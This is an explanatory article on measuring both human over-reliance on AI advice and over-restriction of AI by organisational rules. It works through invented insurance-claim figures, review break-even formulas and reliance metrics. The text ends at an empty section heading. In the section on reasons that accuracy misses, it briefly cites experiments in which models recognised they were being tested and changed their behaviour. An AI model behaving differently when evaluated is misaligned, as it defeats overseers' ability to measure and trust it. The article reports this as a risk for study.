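# Measuring Over-Reliance on AI and Over-Restriction of AI Together

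## Two ways to misallocate a decision between a person and an AI

When people and AI systems share decisions, an organisation can make two kinds of error. People may accept an AI's wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance, or a person or rule may keep an AI from making a decision it would have got right. Researchers studied both errors long before chatbots, in work on autopilots, alarms and statistical forecasts, and most of the current terms date from then.

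Take an insurer that receives 1,000 claims for water damage in a month. An AI system reads each file and recommends paying or refusing. A claims handler, with the same file in front of her, makes the decision. Suppose the insurer later establishes the right answer to every claim and finds that the AI's recommendation was right in 920 of them. With invented figures, the month might look like this:

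| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handler followed the AI | 910 | 30 |
| Handler rejected the AI's answer | 10 | 50 |

Of her 40 wrong decisions, 30 were over-reliance, where she followed a wrong recommendation, and 10 were under-reliance, where she rejected a right one. An override is any human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. She made 60 overrides, and 50 of them were improvements. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, call the four cells correct adherence, detrimental adherence, corrective overriding and detrimental overriding.

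The rate of agreement, here 94 per cent, is the easiest number to collect, but on its own it is nearly useless for judging the handler. A colleague with the same rate might accept 70 of the AI's 80 wrong recommendations and reject 50 of its right ones. She would make 120 wrong decisions, three times as many as the handler. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on this subject, left out several studies because they had recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches of answer.

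An experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows that people can follow an AI's advice more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Participants who saw the two assessments agree still followed the advice more often, while those who saw them conflict behaved no differently.

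### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people deal with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how that affects the performance of the people in charge of it.

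They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who overlook how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose that 1 insurance claim in 100 is fraudulent, and that a fraud detector flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 90 fraudulent ones and 495 honest ones, so about 85 per cent of its alarms are false. A handler who ignores the alarms is right about most of them, but misses the 90 fraudulent claims that the detector flagged.

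*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) links these behaviours to trust, which it defines as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. A second property, resolution, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The insurer's AI might be right on 98 per cent of 800 burst-pipe claims and only 68 per cent of 200 slow-leak claims, which gives the same total of 920. A handler who trusts it at 92 per cent on every file is perfectly calibrated on average, but she will accept its answer on too many slow-leak claims and doubt it too often on burst-pipe claims.

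Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Asking handlers how much they trust the AI therefore cannot replace recording what they do with its recommendations.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other information, even when the two conflict. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through 100 events in a simulated flying task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They were told that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and the students followed it 3.92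 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. Skitka calls these commission errors. The aided students also made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six events on which the aid stayed silent, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Yet they put the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. A general warning to be more sceptical would probably have done them little good, because they already underrated the aid overall and still relied on it too much when it failed.

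Chatbots produce a similar pattern. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could consult an AI while reasoning. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90 per cent of the time and incorrect advice about 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy was about 46 per cent without assistance, 71 per cent when the AI was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong. Consulting the chatbot was optional, so the rates of following its advice cover only people who chose to ask.

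Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to prefer a human judgement to a better algorithmic one. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using data from their applications. Before the paid round, participants saw how a statistical model performed on 15 applicants, how they performed themselves, both, or neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, although human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in this task, and 90 to 97 per cent more in a later one about airline passengers. Across the studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both performances had seen the model do better, and they were still among the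 least likely to choose it. In one of the smaller studies the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better, but a replication with 1,036 people found it. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person err, usually by more, lowered confidence in the person in only one.

Under-reliance and over-reliance can occur in the same workplace, so pushing everyone in one direction won't fix both. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, that operators often under-use automated aids and also rely on them too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both errors among teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases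 where they had started out right. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show which error occurred more often. Strong teams tended to under-rely and weak ones to over-rely, so telling every team to trust the AI more would have helped the strong teams and harmed the weak ones.

### A rejected answer and a forbidden question

Under-reliance occurs when the AI gives a correct answer in a particular case and the handler sets it aside. A restriction acts earlier, by preventing the AI from answering. If the insurer forbids the AI to assess personal injury claims, handlers have no AI advice on those claims to reject. The software may record every override and show no under-reliance, even though the rule has prevented thousands of sound recommendations.

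Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" for managers automating too much, but have only the general term "disuse" for managers automating too little. The separate term "over-restriction" means a rule that withholds decisions from an AI, causing a net loss that no other legitimate reason justifies.

"Net" matters because a ban blocks the AI's wrong answers along with its right ones, and the people who then decide those cases make errors of their own. Suppose the insurer has 200 injury claims, and the AI alone would get 30 of them wrong while handlers alone would get 20 wrong. Banning the AI from these claims blocks 170 correct decisions but is still a good rule, because it prevents 10 errors on balance. The same ban on the 1,000 water-damage claims, where the AI alone would make 80 errors and handlers alone would make 150, adds 70 errors. If the law gives claimants a right to a human decision, the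 insurer still has a legitimate reason for the ban, and the 70 extra errors result from respecting that right, but they are still worth knowing about.

Evidence on whole organisations is thinner than evidence on individuals. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites a survey by Sanders and Manrodt of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors. That fits over-restriction, but firms that adopt algorithms may also have better data or better forecasters, and a firm without an algorithm may simply never have considered one. The experiment on business students is closer to a test of a rule than it first appears, because participants had to choose either the model or themselves for all ten paid forecasts at once, before seeing any of the cases. Based on averages for the whole group, those who chose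 themselves gave up a bonus of $1.78 for one of $1.38.

### Why only one of the errors leaves a record

Suppose the AI wrongly recommends refusing a claim and the handler agrees. The claimant complains, and the insurer finds the AI's dated recommendation in the file and writes an incident report identifying the AI as the cause. Now suppose a rule keeps the AI out and the handler wrongly refuses the same claim by herself. The claimant may still complain, but about the handler. Nobody ran the AI on that file, so nobody can know that it would have recommended payment, and the insurer won't report the rule as the cause. If the rule's only effect was to leave a valid claim in a queue for five weeks, the records contain no error.

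The examples in the research literature are skewed the same way. For misplaced trust, Lee and See cite an Airbus A320 whose pilots left the autopilot on until the plane crashed, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system failed and then ran aground. For misplaced distrust, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Accident investigators reported on the ship, while the paper mills entered the literature because a researcher studied the people who worked there.

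Incident databases share this slant. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to identify cases of over-reliance among 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database. The number of such cases has grown as AI has spread, while their share of all reports has stayed steady. These figures are useful for tracking over-reliance, but the database is unlikely to capture under-reliance, which the paper describes as forfeited benefits, because people rarely report a missed benefit as an incident.

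The experiment by Skitka shows how far such a record can mislead, because it also tested students without an aid. Investigators who looked only at the 12 events where the aid failed would find about 6.4 errors per aided student, and might well recommend switching it off. But on the 88 events where the aid worked, aided students got about 5 wrong and unaided students about 16. Over all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided group 83.68. Switching the aid off would have prevented nearly all the errors the investigators found but increased the total. This comparison treats all events as equally serious, and the aid could do more harm than good if errors on the 12 events where it failed were far more serious than the rest.

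A manager who measures only over-reliance or only over-restriction can also improve the score by making the work worse. The table compares four ways of handling the 1,000 water-damage claims, on which the AI alone is right 920 times and handlers alone are right 850 times. The third row assumes that the insurer splits the claims at random.

| Arrangement | Wrong AI recommendations that took effect | Share of claims decided as the AI recommended | All wrong decisions |
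|---|---|---|---|
| Handler checks every recommendation | 30 | 94% | 40 |
| Recommendations take effect unchecked | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| AI decides half unchecked, handlers decide half without AI | 40 | 50% | 115 |
| No AI | 0 | 0% | 150 |

(The AI-recommendation share in the last two rows counts only claims that the AI assessed.)

The first arrangement produces the fewest wrong decisions, but it doesn't score best on either the AI's errors or adoption. If the insurer tracks only the AI's errors, the last arrangement scores best. The insurer can always reduce those errors by giving the AI fewer claims, and they reach zero when there are 150 wrong decisions a month. If the insurer tracks only adoption, the second arrangement scores best. A handler can always raise her adoption score by checking less, but raising adoption from 94 to 100 per cent this way doubles the wrong decisions from 40 to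 80.

Measuring AI errors per AI decision, instead of counting them, does not fix the problem. The insurer can confine the AI to burst pipes, where it is right 98 per cent of the time, and report a low error rate while handlers struggle with everything else. Only the last column cannot be improved this way, and it is the hardest to fill in because it requires the right answer for every claim, including those the AI never saw.

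## Choosing the comparison and putting a price on each error

Before the insurer counts wrong decisions, it has to define what counts as one decision and what makes it wrong, and choose which arrangements to compare. Any of these choices can reverse the result.

### The unit of decision and the right answer

A water-damage claim may involve several decisions, such as whether the policy covers the damage and how much to pay. An AI can be good at one and bad at another. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work common in financial firms. In one task, the models had to judge whether an account's closing balance matched its transactions and, if not, how far off it was. One model scored 93 per cent overall but only 32 per cent on this task. It did about as well as chance on the yes-or-no question and much worse on the amount.

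A workable unit is the smallest decision that the insurer could separately give to the AI or keep from it. This unit may need to be divided further if the consequences of an error depend on how the result is used. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a date, which may matter little in a search index but is critical when it determines a filing deadline.

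The insurer also needs a source for the right answer. If it uses what a senior handler would have decided, the AI can never beat a senior handler, because every improvement on her judgement counts as an error. Written answer keys can also mark correct answers as errors. In Ahuja's test, one key wrongly recorded a client as meeting legal size thresholds. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and the error was found only because a result looked implausible.

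In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) counts work as defective if the task's owner would send it back, and recommends that auditors judge the finished work without knowing whether the worker had AI help. Two people can label each difficult case independently, and either may answer "ambiguous".

### Three arrangements to compare

The basic comparison is between a person without AI (human alone), a person who sees the AI's output (assisted), and the AI without a person (AI alone). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared all three using about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between releasing an arrested person on a signature and requiring cash bail. A formula with nine main inputs scored the person's risk and recommended one or the other, and the researchers randomly selected the hearings in which the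 judge saw the recommendation. They judged each decision by whether the person would miss court or commit a new offence if released on a signature, which nobody can observe for people who were required to post cash bail.

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not reduce the rate of wrong decisions. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because it would have required bail from people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse. These systems are old, so the result does not apply to current ones, but the study's design can still be used. The researchers had the formula's recommendation for every hearing, so they could assess AI alone without letting the formula decide a case.

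A person adds most when she knows something the AI does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's advice as independent of their own information even when both rest on the same evidence. A handler who reads a surveyor's report and finds that the AI agrees with her may count two confirmations when the AI has only read the same report. If the person's information and the AI's overlap little, a person assisted by the AI does best at first, but the AI alone overtakes this arrangement as it improves.

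The right benchmark for an AI system is what would realistically happen without it. The insurer's handlers working alone get 150 claims in 1,000 wrong, so an AI that gets 80 wrong does better than the realistic alternative, though worse than a perfect decision-maker. The alternative may also be a different AI system. Lijo compared financial briefs written by a cheap model and checked by a stronger one with briefs that the stronger model wrote by itself. Neither arrangement let an error through, but the checked briefs cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

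### When review pays for itself

The choice between the assisted arrangement and AI alone comes down to whether human review is worth its cost. Suppose that the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and that reviewers catch a share *h* of its errors. If each uncorrected error costs *C*, review saves *e·h·C* per case on average. Reviewers also wrongly reverse a share *f* of the AI's correct outputs, at a cost of *F* each, which loses (1 − *e*)·*f·F*. Every review costs *r* in staff time and delay. The gain per case is therefore:

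*e·h·C* − (1 − *e*)·*f·F* − *r*

Setting this to zero and solving for *e* gives the error rate at which review breaks even:

*e* = (*f·F* + *r*) / (*h·C* + *f·F*)

In an illustrative case, reviewers catch half of the AI's errors and reverse 2 per cent of its correct outputs. An AI error costs 1,000, a wrong reversal 200 and a review 6. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is (4 + 6) / (500 + 4), or about 2 per cent. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, review saves about 15 a case. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, review loses about 5 a case, even though reviewers still catch half of the errors.

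| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Reviewers catch 90% of errors | 1.1% |
| Reviewers catch 25% of errors | 3.9% |
| Reviewers reverse 10% of correct outputs | 5.0% |
| A review costs 30 | 6.7% |
| An AI error costs 10,000 | 0.2% |

If *r* is at least as large as *h·C*, review never saves money, however bad the AI is. The insurer would then do better to improve the review, or to stop using the AI for the task if handlers perform better on their own.

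The insurer can calculate *h* and *f* from the four cells of its own records. The handler who rejected 50 of 80 wrong recommendations and 10 of 920 right ones has an *h* of 62.5 per cent and an *f* of about 1.1 per cent. These rates can change. Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as the AI becomes more reliable, and their beliefs about its reliability also matter. Lijo gave an AI reviewer drafts of which 30 per cent contained an error. It caught every error when told the true rate, but only a quarter of them when told the rate was 3 per cent.

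An average error rate can also hide which cases are worth reviewing. The insurer's AI gets 2 per cent of its 800 burst-pipe claims wrong and 32 per cent of its 200 slow-leak claims. At the example's costs and reviewer rates, reviewing all 1,000 claims gains about 30,300 a month, but only about 60 of that comes from the 800 burst-pipe claims. When reviewers are scarce, the cheapest policy starts with the cases with the largest expected saving, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows, and each further review is worth no more than the one before.

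Checking only some of a tool's output requires a way to tell which parts need checking. In Ahuja's test, when the tool stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything and would have had to check all of its output. Requiring the tool to cite sources and rate its confidence cut the share they would have to check to 49 per cent, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1 per cent limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

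The insurer must also know *e* well enough to act on it, and a run of correct answers does not prove that *e* is zero. The insurer needs about 150 audited cases without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the 2 per cent break-even point, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1 per cent. Both figures assume independent cases, so 150 claims from one flooded street would be much weaker evidence.

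### Whose costs, and how precise

*C* depends on whose losses are counted. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who bears the effort of checking but only part of the loss from an error. She may rationally delegate work to the AI without checking it, even when this leaves her employer worse off, and a small difference in her ability to spot errors can determine whether she checks carefully or not at all. Claimants also have losses, such as a repair they cannot afford, which the insurer will leave out unless someone deliberately adds them.

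*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends that businesses set the cost of each error through a documented process and express it in money only where evidence supports the estimate. Otherwise, they should report severity classes and the error rate in each.

A rough weight for each error is often enough. Lijo reports the weight at which a decision would change and leaves readers to judge which side of it they are on. For example, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who had the model and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60 per cent got the answer right. Those without it took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 per cent got it right. The help was worth having only if correcting a wrong answer later would take less than about 47 minutes.

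The same calculation works for the review formula. At a 5 per cent error rate, review is worthwhile if an AI error costs more than about 390. At 1 per cent, the error must cost more than about 2,000. Two managers who put the cost at 500 and 1,500 can therefore agree to review at 5 per cent and not at 1 per cent.

### Is caution the safer error?

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) argues that under-reliance matters less than over-reliance. In the study, 61 community health workers in rural India read mock chatbot answers and said whether they would follow them. On routine questions, they said they would follow 85 per cent of the correct answers and 59 per cent of the incorrect ones. The paper argues that a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing.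 A worker who follows an incorrect answer may give a patient the wrong dose.

In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, too much caution also does less harm than too much trust. In an example where finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses 7 minutes. But the over-cautious worker in this model still uses the AI's draft and never spoils a correct one, so she loses only the extra time she spends checking. The result therefore supports careful checking, but it does not show that rejecting or banning the AI is safe.

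Rejecting the AI, like banning it, should be judged by its net effect, which depends on how good existing practice is. If people would be wrong in a share *b* of cases without the AI, and the AI is wrong in a share *e*, always rejecting the AI changes the error rate by *b* − *e* compared with always accepting it. When the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, rejection prevents 5 errors per 100 cases if existing practice is wrong in 5 per cent, but adds 20 if existing practice is wrong in 30 per cent. The argument for caution is stronger if the AI's errors are more harmful than people's. If they do twice as much harm, for example, rejection is better whenever *b* is less than twice *e*.

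Wadhwa and colleagues did not measure *b*, but the setting they describe gives reason to doubt that it is low. The health workers often have limited training, little supervision and slow access to experts. One said she rarely has a phone signal at the childcare centre where she works.

Better evidence on existing practice comes from Kenya. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of likely mistakes. Independent physicians found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among those clinicians. The study's figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half a treatment error. Clinicians had to open an earlier version of the tool themselves. They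 used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored its advice when it was correct. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between clinicians with and without the tool. Several of the researchers work for the clinics or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and had experts rate the answers of local clinicians and five AI models. All five models scored higher than the clinicians on every measure. The raters seemed to favour longer and more structured answers, which may explain part of the gap. Yet the comparison may still make existing practice look better than it is, because the clinicians stood in for an advice service that the health workers do not have.

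People who distrust an AI may rely on something worse instead. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) searched the web for every question and preferred the results to the chatbot's answers, although searching can strengthen belief in misinformation. Participants who judged a question too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both wrong and right.

Reducing one error does not necessarily increase the other. When the chatbot in the Indian study wrote in the voice of the health department, workers followed 91 per cent of its correct answers to routine questions and only 9 per cent of its incorrect ones, although these figures are based on about 30 responses.

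### Reasons that accuracy does not capture

A restriction can be right even when the AI makes fewer errors than people do, because a rare error may be catastrophic. An error that occurs once in 100,000 cases and costs 5 million adds 50 to the average cost of a case, more than three times what review gained in the example at a 5 per cent error rate. An audit of 150 cases would almost certainly miss it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue for stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than on drafts that can still be changed.

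An AI can also make the same error many times at once. If an insurer handles 1,000 claims a month and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a wrong decision, it can expect about 20 errors a month and will almost never see 40. If there is instead a 2 per cent chance each month that a flaw in the AI causes it to decide every claim wrongly, the average is still 20, but one bad month could exhaust the insurer's reserves.

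Accountability is a separate concern. A claimant may need someone who can explain a decision and has the authority to change it, but that does not always require a person to make every decision. Caputo (2025) suggests in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that an AI could do the technical work of setting a safety threshold while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result.

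People may also have a right to a human decision, or feel that a machine's judgement denies them dignity, however accurate it is. Such legal duties can change. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the European Union has delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A company that cites those obligations to justify a restriction should therefore record when they begin to apply.

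The last reason is that the AI may have flaws that nobody has found. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models recognised they were being tested and changed their behaviour, so an error rate measured in testing may not hold in use. The measured error rate also leaves out the value of keeping people able to notice and reverse the AI's decisions. This argument is strongest when the restriction is temporary and someone is looking for the flaws while it lasts.

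### Recording a reason and its price

Caputo explains that American courts require government agencies to give their true reasons for a decision and reject plausible justifications made up afterwards. An organisation can hold itself to the same standard by recording why it is imposing a restriction, who decided, and when to review it, at the time it imposes the restriction.

| Reason | What to record | What would weaken it |
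|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophic error | The harm, its cost and how much the restriction lowers its probability | A payment cap would prevent the same harm |
| Many identical errors | How many cases one flaw could affect before someone noticed | A daily limit on cases would contain it |
| Accountability | Who answers for the decision and what she can change | She has no time or authority to change anything |
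| Right to a human decision | The source of the right and the date it applies from | A handler who sees the AI's advice would satisfy it |
| Unknown flaws | What evidence the organisation is collecting, and by when | Nobody is collecting any |

The record should also include the cost of the ban. Compared with AI alone, banning the AI from water-damage claims adds 70 errors a month. At 1,000 per error, that costs 70,000 a month, before counting handlers' time. If the ban is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost 50 million, it is worth the cost only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least 0.14 percentage points a month. The insurer may not know the true reduction, but its managers can discuss whether 0.14 points is plausible.

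If the ban is instead meant to respect a right to a human decision, the insurer should check whether a narrower rule would also respect that right. Handlers who see the AI's recommendation still make every decision themselves, and they make 40 errors instead of 150. If the law allows handlers to see the recommendation, the right does not justify the ban, and the insurer needs another reason to accept the 110 additional errors.

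An auditor can call a restriction unjustified if the comparison shows a net loss and none of the reasons for the restriction outweighs that loss. If no reason is recorded, the auditor should first ask the people who made the rule, because they may have had a good reason and never written it down. If nobody has compared the arrangements, the finding is "unknown". Some reasons, such as dignity, have no agreed monetary value. In those cases, the auditor can report how many errors the restriction causes and let the people with authority over the rule decide whether the restriction is worth those errors.

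## Recording each case and calculating the loss

The four-cell table for the water-damage claims shows what the handler did with each recommendation, but not what she would have decided without it. She followed the AI on 910 claims where it was right, but she may have reached most of those answers, or none of them, on her own. To measure how much the AI changed her decisions, the insurer needs to record her answer before she sees the AI's.

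Suppose the insurer tries this with 1,000 claims for stolen goods, each of which the handler must either pay or refuse. She reads the file and enters a first answer. The software then shows her the AI's answer, and she enters a final answer, which takes effect. Later the insurer establishes the right answer for every claim. The figures are again invented.

### What to record

The log needs four entries for each claim: the handler's first answer, the AI's answer, her final answer and the true outcome. Once the insurer knows the outcome, it can mark each of the three answers right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, list all eight, with the names that different researchers have given them. For the theft claims, the counts are:

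| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 720 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 96 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |

The two zeros assume that the handler never changes her answer when the AI agrees with it. Her first answers were right on 800 claims, the AI's answers on 880 and her final answers on 872. The AI helped her get 72 more claims right, but she would have got another 8 right by accepting everything it recommended. This is a common result. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

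If the insurer had not recorded the handler's first answers, the eight rows would merge into four cells, and it could not tell how often she used the AI's advice to correct a mistake. The AI was right on 880 claims. She already had the right answer on 720 of them, and on the other 160 she took the AI's answer only 96 times, or 60 per cent. The four cells would show only that her final answer matched the AI's on 816 of the 880 claims, or 93 per cent, which would make her use of good advice look excellent.

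She and the AI both ended up wrong on 64 claims. On 40 of these, she had made the same mistake before she saw the AI's answer, but an auditor without her first answers would attribute all 64 errors to over-reliance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) regard this distinction as ethical as well as statistical, because it matters whether an AI led someone to abandon a right answer or the person could not have solved the case anyway.

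The software has to save the handler's first answer before it displays the AI's, or handlers will fill theirs in afterwards. It should also save the version of the AI, whether the handler opened its answer, and the facts about the claim she could see at the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a reason when they agree with a recommendation as well as when they disagree. If only disagreement requires a written reason, handlers can finish claims faster by agreeing. The true outcome may stay blank, because some decisions prevent anyone from observing it.

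A first answer is only useful if it is a real attempt. A handler who expects to see the AI's answer next may enter a careless first answer and then correct it, which makes the AI seem more helpful than it is. The insurer can check for this by withholding the AI on a small random sample of claims. If handlers get 85 per cent of those claims right, but only 80 per cent of their first answers on other claims are right, they are probably not trying hard on their first answers.

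Another way to find out what people would have done without the AI is to give the same cases to different people, some of whom see the AI's recommendation and some of whom don't. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did this with reviewers who checked debt collectors' court filings against a list of legal requirements. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, reviewers who saw it tended to get slightly fewer cases right than those who did not. This design adds no step to anyone's work, but it measures only the net effect on a group. If the AI misled five reviewers and prompted five others to look again and correct themselves, the difference would be zero.

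### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the log in two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where she was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which she kept the right answer, out of those where she was first right and the AI was wrong.

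RAIR = 96 / 160 = 60%

RSR = 56 / 80 = 70%

Both rates leave out the 760 claims on which the handler and the AI initially agreed. When all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she and the AI are both wrong at first and she then finds the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues count that as collaboration, since she relied on neither. This cannot happen often on yes-or-no questions, but it can when there are many possible answers. In the quiz tournament that *AI, Take the Wheel* studied, teams reached a right answer in 5.5 per cent of the cases where neither they nor their AIs had one at first.

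The number of right final answers follows directly from the two rates:

720 + (RAIR × 160) + (RSR × 80) = 720 + 96 + 56 = 872

Raising RAIR by 10 percentage points would therefore gain 16 right answers, and raising RSR by the same amount would gain 8. Neither rate means much without the other, because a handler who always takes the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of zero, and one who never takes it has the reverse. A handler who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin scores about 50 per cent on both and gets 840 claims right. The handler in the example does better than chance, so she can partly tell good advice from bad.

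The accuracy of final answers would not show this because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, the same gain can come from following correct advice more often or from distinguishing it better from incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues tested 200 people in the experiment that introduced the two rates. Explanations of the AI's advice raised RAIR, meaning that people accepted correct advice more often, but did not significantly change RSR, the rate at which they rejected incorrect advice.

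Each rate uses only a small part of the log, so the insurer must log many cases to estimate it precisely. The handler's RAIR is based on 160 cases and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 52 to 68 per cent. Her RSR is based on 80 cases, and its interval is about 60 to 80 per cent. A colleague who had handled 100 claims would have about eight cases for her RSR, far too few to judge her by. The insurer can pool the claims of a whole team or collect them for longer, but it should not rank individual handlers on a month's work.

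### Bad luck and bad judgement

RAIR and RSR both score the handler by how each claim turned out, which she could not know when she decided. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this kind of scoring confuses bad luck with bad judgement. If an AI is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of claim and the handler is usually wrong, she should follow it every time. She will then be wrong on one claim in ten, and an auditor who looks only at the outcome will call that over-reliance.

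They also found that hindsight can lead researchers to contradict themselves. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would have gained by following it more, so they seem to under-rely on it. Yet researchers in several studies with this result traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong recommendations, and concluded that people over-relied. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had already proposed separate names for the two standards. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance on whether following it offered the better chance of being right.

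To grade the handler's strategy, the insurer needs to know what she could have recognised in advance. Suppose that in 150 of the 240 claims on which she and the AI disagreed, the claimant sent receipts, which the AI reads quickly and accurately. The other 90 claims had no receipts, and the decision depended on things like the claimant's account of an inherited necklace.

| | With receipts | Without receipts |
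|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 150 | 90 |
| AI right | 130 | 30 |
| Handler's first answer right | 20 | 60 |
| Handler followed the AI | 105 | 15 |
| Right answers from following it | 91 | 5 |
| Handler kept her own answer | 45 | 75 |
| Right answers from keeping it | 6 | 50 |

The best policy is to follow the AI when there are receipts and keep her own answer when there are none. She did so on 180 of the 240 claims.

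Judged by outcomes alone, she made 88 errors by rejecting 64 of the AI's right answers and accepting 24 wrong ones. But 39 of those errors followed good decisions. She sensibly followed the AI on 14 claims with receipts where it was wrong, and sensibly kept her own answer on 25 without receipts where the AI was right. The other 49 errors followed poor decisions. She also made poor decisions on 11 claims but got them right by luck. The best policy would have corrected the 49 errors but got those 11 claims wrong, for a net gain of 38 correct claims.

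The groups also provide a benchmark for RAIR and RSR. Someone who followed the best policy on every claim would have a RAIR of 130/160, or 81 per cent, and an RSR of 60/80, or 75 per cent. Nobody could reach 100 per cent on both without knowing the outcomes. The handler's RSR of 70 per cent is close to that policy's, but her RAIR of 60 per cent is well below it.

### Dividing the loss in two

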